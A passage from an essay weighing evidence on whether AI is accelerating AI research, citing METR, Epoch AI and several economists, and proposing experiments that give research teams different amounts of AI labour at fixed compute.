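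Naam's figures are good evidence that AI cannot yet replace research staff, but weaker evidence about whether it accelerates progress, because METR found that Anthropic's progress had doubled mostly through AI working as an assistant. METR's finding also weakens Naam's claim in September that progress showed no sign of speeding up, at least for Anthropic. Still, progress can speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI found that an earlier acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, whose scores improved two to three times as fast. One of its four measures showed no acceleration.

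The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an explosion is near, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. They estimate that each step of AI progress has cost more than the last, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Dwarkesh Patel, by contrast, argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where in about three years models went from failing at four-digit addition to solving a famous open problem. He thinks many easy discoveries remain for a system that can search without stopping. But a mathematician can check a proof without training a large model, so the comparison is weakest for the AI research that depends most on compute.

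### Changing one input at a time

Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment that would provide direct evidence on the disagreement. A company would give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute for experiments, and compare their progress. Because this would be expensive, they suggest using AI labour instead of people. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

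The survey is unlikely to settle much, because managers cannot tell apart the effects that different elasticities of substitution between labour and chips would have when labour doubles. With equal weights and fixed chips, doubling labour makes research 1.33 times as fast if the elasticity is 0.5, 1.41 times if it is 1, and 1.46 times if it is 2. With a hundred times the labour, research would be about 2, 10 or 30 times as fast.

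A useful experiment therefore needs a very large difference in AI labour between teams with equal compute for experiments. That is now possible, since OpenAI has increased its use of coding agents by about that much. The company would also have to count the compute that runs the agents separately, or the teams with more AI labour would simply have more chips.

Researchers would then have to test the resulting ideas in a large training run, because the two sides also disagree about whether small experiments are enough. If the teams with a hundred times the AI labour produced about twice as many improvements that still work at full scale, more AI researchers would soon add little progress without more chips. If they produced ten times as many, a company could make a lot of progress on the chips it already has.
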